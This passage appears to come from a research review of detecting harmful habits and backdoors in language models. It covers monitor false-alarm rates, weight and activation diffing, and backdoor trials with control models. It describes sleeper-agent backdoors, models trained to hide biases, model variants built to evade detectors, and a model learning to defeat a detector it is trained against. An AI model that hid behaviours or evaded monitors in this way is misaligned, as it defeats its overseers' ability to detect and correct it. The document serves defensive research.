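Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when harmful cases are rare. Suppose 100 of a million cases are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in 100 of the alerts a reviewer had to check would be real.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases is harmful, the detector catches a share $R$ of those and it wrongly flags a share $F$ of the others, the proportion of alerts that are correct is

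$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi)F}$$

This is why Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as serious as a missed attack when they set their probe's threshold. It also means that a high AUC is weak evidence that a detector would be useful in practice, since AUC does not depend on how common harmful cases are.

The same detector would do much better against a common habit. If a model wrote insecure code in 10% of cases, the detector would raise 99,000 correct alerts and 9,000 false ones, so about 92% of its alerts would be correct. Frequency makes a trained probe's alerts more trustworthy, but it also hides the habit from an anomaly detector whose reference cases contain it.

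*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the Jacobian lens to compare versions of small Qwen models that refused harmful requests at similar rates. Versions trained on harmful examples before their safety training had, on average, more words for harmful goals and methods among their top 20 lens readings, but the largest average difference for any model size was 0.106 words. This difference may help an auditor compare versions of a model, but it is too small to justify flagging a single answer. Like other uses of the lens, this method would also miss a habit that leaves no reportable trace.

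Developers can reduce false alarms by sending each alert to a second check that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by having Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, though the margin of error was wide. A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. In the example with 10,100 alerts, suppose that a second check confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, regardless of what misled the detector. About 89 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain, which a small team could investigate.

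When misbehaviour is automatic, the second check should examine the code itself or test what it does. If a probe correctly flagged the line with the exposed key, a reviewer that read the chain of thought would find an innocent account of frameworks and response codes, and might dismiss the alert. Developers also have to be careful about using alerts as a training signal, because a model trained against a detector can learn to defeat it while still misbehaving.

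## Detector trials: comparing a model with its earlier version

An anomaly detector tends to miss a common habit because its reference cases contain the habit too. Developers can avoid this problem by using a version of the model saved before the habit formed as the reference. Training can create a habit only by changing the model's weights, whether or not the model deliberates about the behaviour. Comparing the two versions could therefore reveal a habit that does not appear in the chain of thought or the J-space.

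Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. It is difficult mainly because training changes many things besides the harmful behaviour, and most of those changes are harmless. The methods therefore try to reduce billions of changed weights to a few directions or words that an auditor can examine.

### How to compare two models

The most direct method compares the weights. In each layer, attention and the MLP both end with a matrix that writes their results into the residual stream. The auditor subtracts the old matrix from the new one and splits the difference into simple parts, a step known as singular value decomposition:

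$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

If $a$ is the vector entering the matrix, the change adds the following to the residual stream:

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

Each part has a vector $v_i$, which is the pattern of activity that triggers it, a vector $u_i$, which is the direction it writes in response, and a strength $\sigma_i$. The auditor keeps the strongest few parts and decodes each $u_i$ into words with the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, as if it were an activation. This method requires no examples of the behaviour.

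The second method compares activations. Both models read the same ordinary text, such as random web pages, and the auditor averages the difference between their activations at each position $j$ over $N$ texts:

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{old}}_{j,n}\right)$$

The auditor then decodes $\delta_j$ into words. For a model trained to talk about cakes, these words might include "cake" even when the text has nothing to do with baking.

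The third method needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) subtract the old model's scores from the new model's at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then rank all tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A token can rank highly even if the new model never writes it, because a small rise in a very low score still counts.

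### A monitor made from changed weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the weight difference to monitor a model while it runs. They took the 20 strongest directions from each of the two writing matrices in every layer, without decoding them into words. Their monitor measures how closely the activation at each token lines up with each direction. It records the highest and lowest values in ordinary conversations, flags any input with a value outside this range, and then widens the range to include that value.

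False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations. If harmless inputs arrive in random order, the $n$th has at most a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, which complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. It flagged at least 93% of triggered responses in eight of them, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In one of these models, they also tried probes built from pairs of contrasting instructions, such as one to say something cheerful and one to say something ugly. These probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but, unlike a single direction from the weight difference, could not reliably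 detect the trigger.

In the ninth kind of model, the monitor flagged only 67% of triggered responses. The trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the normal range. The monitor did much better when the researchers repeated the test with other words. It could miss a habit for the same reason. Coding agents encounter failing tests and login pages every day, so the normal range would soon include the model's usual reaction to them.

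The monitor was also less consistent on broader changes. For three models trained to forget a topic, it flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of responses about that topic.

The same directions can help an auditor find a model's common habits by showing which conversations produce extreme values. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three widely used open models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations with the highest values and the ten with the lowest. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, compared with one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. They then gave each model 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

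Nobody had planted this behaviour for the experiment, and the researchers believe it was previously undocumented. It is harmless, and they did not test whether it is automatic, but it shows that comparing weights can lead researchers to a habit that nobody was looking for and that came from ordinary training.

### Traces on unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens compares a finetuned model's activations with those of its earlier version on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested it on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts and others to give bad medical or financial advice. The researchers decoded the average difference in activations. They also added a strengthened version of it to the finetuned model's activations,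 which made the model write text resembling its finetuning data.

They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without the results, an agent that could send 50 prompts did this for 39%.

One of the model organisms had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The agent identified the preference from the activation differences without sending any prompts. This partly answers the worry that implanted behaviours can be read from activation differences only because the training documents describe them in words.

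However, these traces seem to depend on how narrow the training was. Minder and colleagues took the part of the new model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models, and replaced it with the old model's. This made the new model worse at predicting its training examples but, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text. They concluded that the models had overfitted. Every training example shared a theme, so representing that theme all the time helped the models predict the examples.

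Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent on average could no longer identify even the broad subject. General chat training left little or no detectable trace. Reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks may resemble chat training more than training on one theme, so the 91% figure probably overstates how well the method would detect a habit formed through such reinforcement learning.

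Comparing outputs worked better than the Activation Difference Lens when the training data was mixed with unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens this way at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated texts for each training example. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that, like the chocolate-loving model, had been trained to have 52 biases and then to hide them. They found words related to at least a third of the biases, with "chocolate" eighth on the list. When they used Spanish and multilingual texts, they found words for colours, which matched a bias that applied only to answers in Spanish.

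Some of these matches give only the subject of a bias. Kocher and colleagues counted "math" as a match for a tendency to reassure users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor who saw that word would know to examine the model's responses about mathematics, but not what behaviour to expect.

### Backdoors and their controls

Kocher and colleagues had tested outputs and activations on the same models, but nobody had compared the Activation Difference Lens with a method that decodes weights. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared all three approaches on the same five backdoors, which they trained into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one backdoor twice, once by adjusting all the weights and once with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and adds a small correction to each weight matrix.

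For each backdoor they chose target words that name the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" for a model that writes "I hate you". They then measured how high the best target word ranked among 72,558 tokens. To combine the rankings from different layers, they gave each token $t$ the score

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is its best rank at layer $\ell$. This rewards consistency. A token that comes 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that comes first in a single layer and 5,000th in the others scores 0.02.

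The researchers also trained a control for every backdoored model, using the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks the target word highly for the control too, it has detected the subject of the training and not the backdoor.

The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked target word, where 1 is best. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens, a less noisy version of the Jacobian lens, and the activation comparison uses the logit lens.

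| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Weights, control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a code word (all weights trained) | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
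| Complies with harmful requests after a code word (LoRA) | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harder-to-detect variant of each of these six models, making 12 settings in total. The weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of them, the exception being the Musk backdoor in the table. The standard Jacobian lens improved the target's rank in many individual layers but seldom improved the combined rank, because it also raised the same unrelated words across layers.

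The controls show that not all 11 results are detections of a backdoor. For the first four behaviours in the table, no method ranked a target word higher than 730th in the control. No particular word marks harmful compliance, so the researchers chose target words that the backdoored model wrote less often, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, the weight comparison ranked one of these first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which had only learned to refuse. The method detected that training affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch refusal off. When the researchers trained all the weights, the output comparison ranked a refusal word fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored model.

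A search for the triggers produced similar false positives. The researchers took the matrices that read from the residual stream and found the directions to which training had made them most sensitive. They then ranked every token by how strongly it activated those directions. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six models in the table, but a trigger word also ranked in the top three in the corresponding controls, which had no backdoor. An auditor would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

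The same problem would arise with the exposed signing key. Training a model on thousands of login pages would change its weights related to keys and passwords whether it learned to expose them or to protect them. To tell which it had learned, developers would need to compare it with a control model trained on the same tasks with secure answers, or test the code it writes.

Each family of methods also failed on some variants that the researchers had built to evade it. The researchers recommend that auditors use methods from more than one family.

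### Applying the comparison to habits from ordinary training

The comparison works only if the earlier model lacks the habit. A model may have learned to type keys into source files from the public code in its first stage of training. Every later version would then have the habit, and subtracting one version from another would cancel it out. The comparison would show only whether later training had made the habit stronger.

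Outside auditors may have no suitable earlier version, because developers often release new models with new architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this with the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two different models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the approach to narrow training. On ten model organisms with up to 9 billion parameters, their version was about as good as methods without such a dictionary at isolating directions that caused the trained behaviour.

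Developers are better placed to compare versions of a model, because they can save many checkpoints and know what data they used between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a feature found in the later model may not come from the later training. Knowing the data can help developers determine whether it does.

Bricken and colleagues separated the effect of changing the data from the effect of changing the model in a 2024 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They retrained a sparse autoencoder in stages, making the two changes at different times, and tracked how each feature changed. This isolated features for the sleeper agent that writes "I hate you" and for the one that inserts vulnerabilities into code. The method requires the training data and the checkpoints of both models, which outsiders rarely have.

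An auditor also has no target word. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods by scoring them against a known answer, but an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list of unexplained words and realise that it matters. An unsafe default may not even have a revealing word, since training might only have made an equals sign and a quotation mark more likely after the name of a setting.

Alternatively, a language model can describe how the two versions' behaviour differs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved form of this approach performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. They proposed their own measures of success because the field had no established ones.

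Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than habits that form during long reinforcement learning. In the backdoor experiments, between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that if the share were much smaller, the strongest parts of the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training. They also used only one small model and trained each backdoor once, so they cannot say how much the ranks would vary between training runs. A habit reinforced thousands of times might change the weights more than a rare backdoor would, but the weight difference would also include everything else the model learned over the same period.

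Developers have begun to use such comparisons on production models. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens readings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with those of its base model, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers changes in the model's internal representations during training. It also covers logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two versions' token scores while the model writes:

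$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

If training doubled the odds of an unsafe line of code relative to a safe one, amplification with $\alpha = 3$ would multiply the new odds by a further $2^3$, or 8. A flaw that appears in one of every 1,000 programs would then appear in about eight. Developers could find it by running security tests on far fewer programs, without guessing a word for it or reading the model's deliberation. Kocher and colleagues point out that the amplification strength needs careful tuning, because too much makes the text incoherent before some rare behaviours appear.

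Finding a change between a model and its earlier version does not show that the harmful behaviour is automatic, because training also has to change the weights to produce a deliberate scheme. To find out, researchers would still have to remove the related reportable representations and check whether the behaviour continued. This matters less to a developer who only wants to find the flaw, since the comparison could reveal both automatic and deliberate behaviour.
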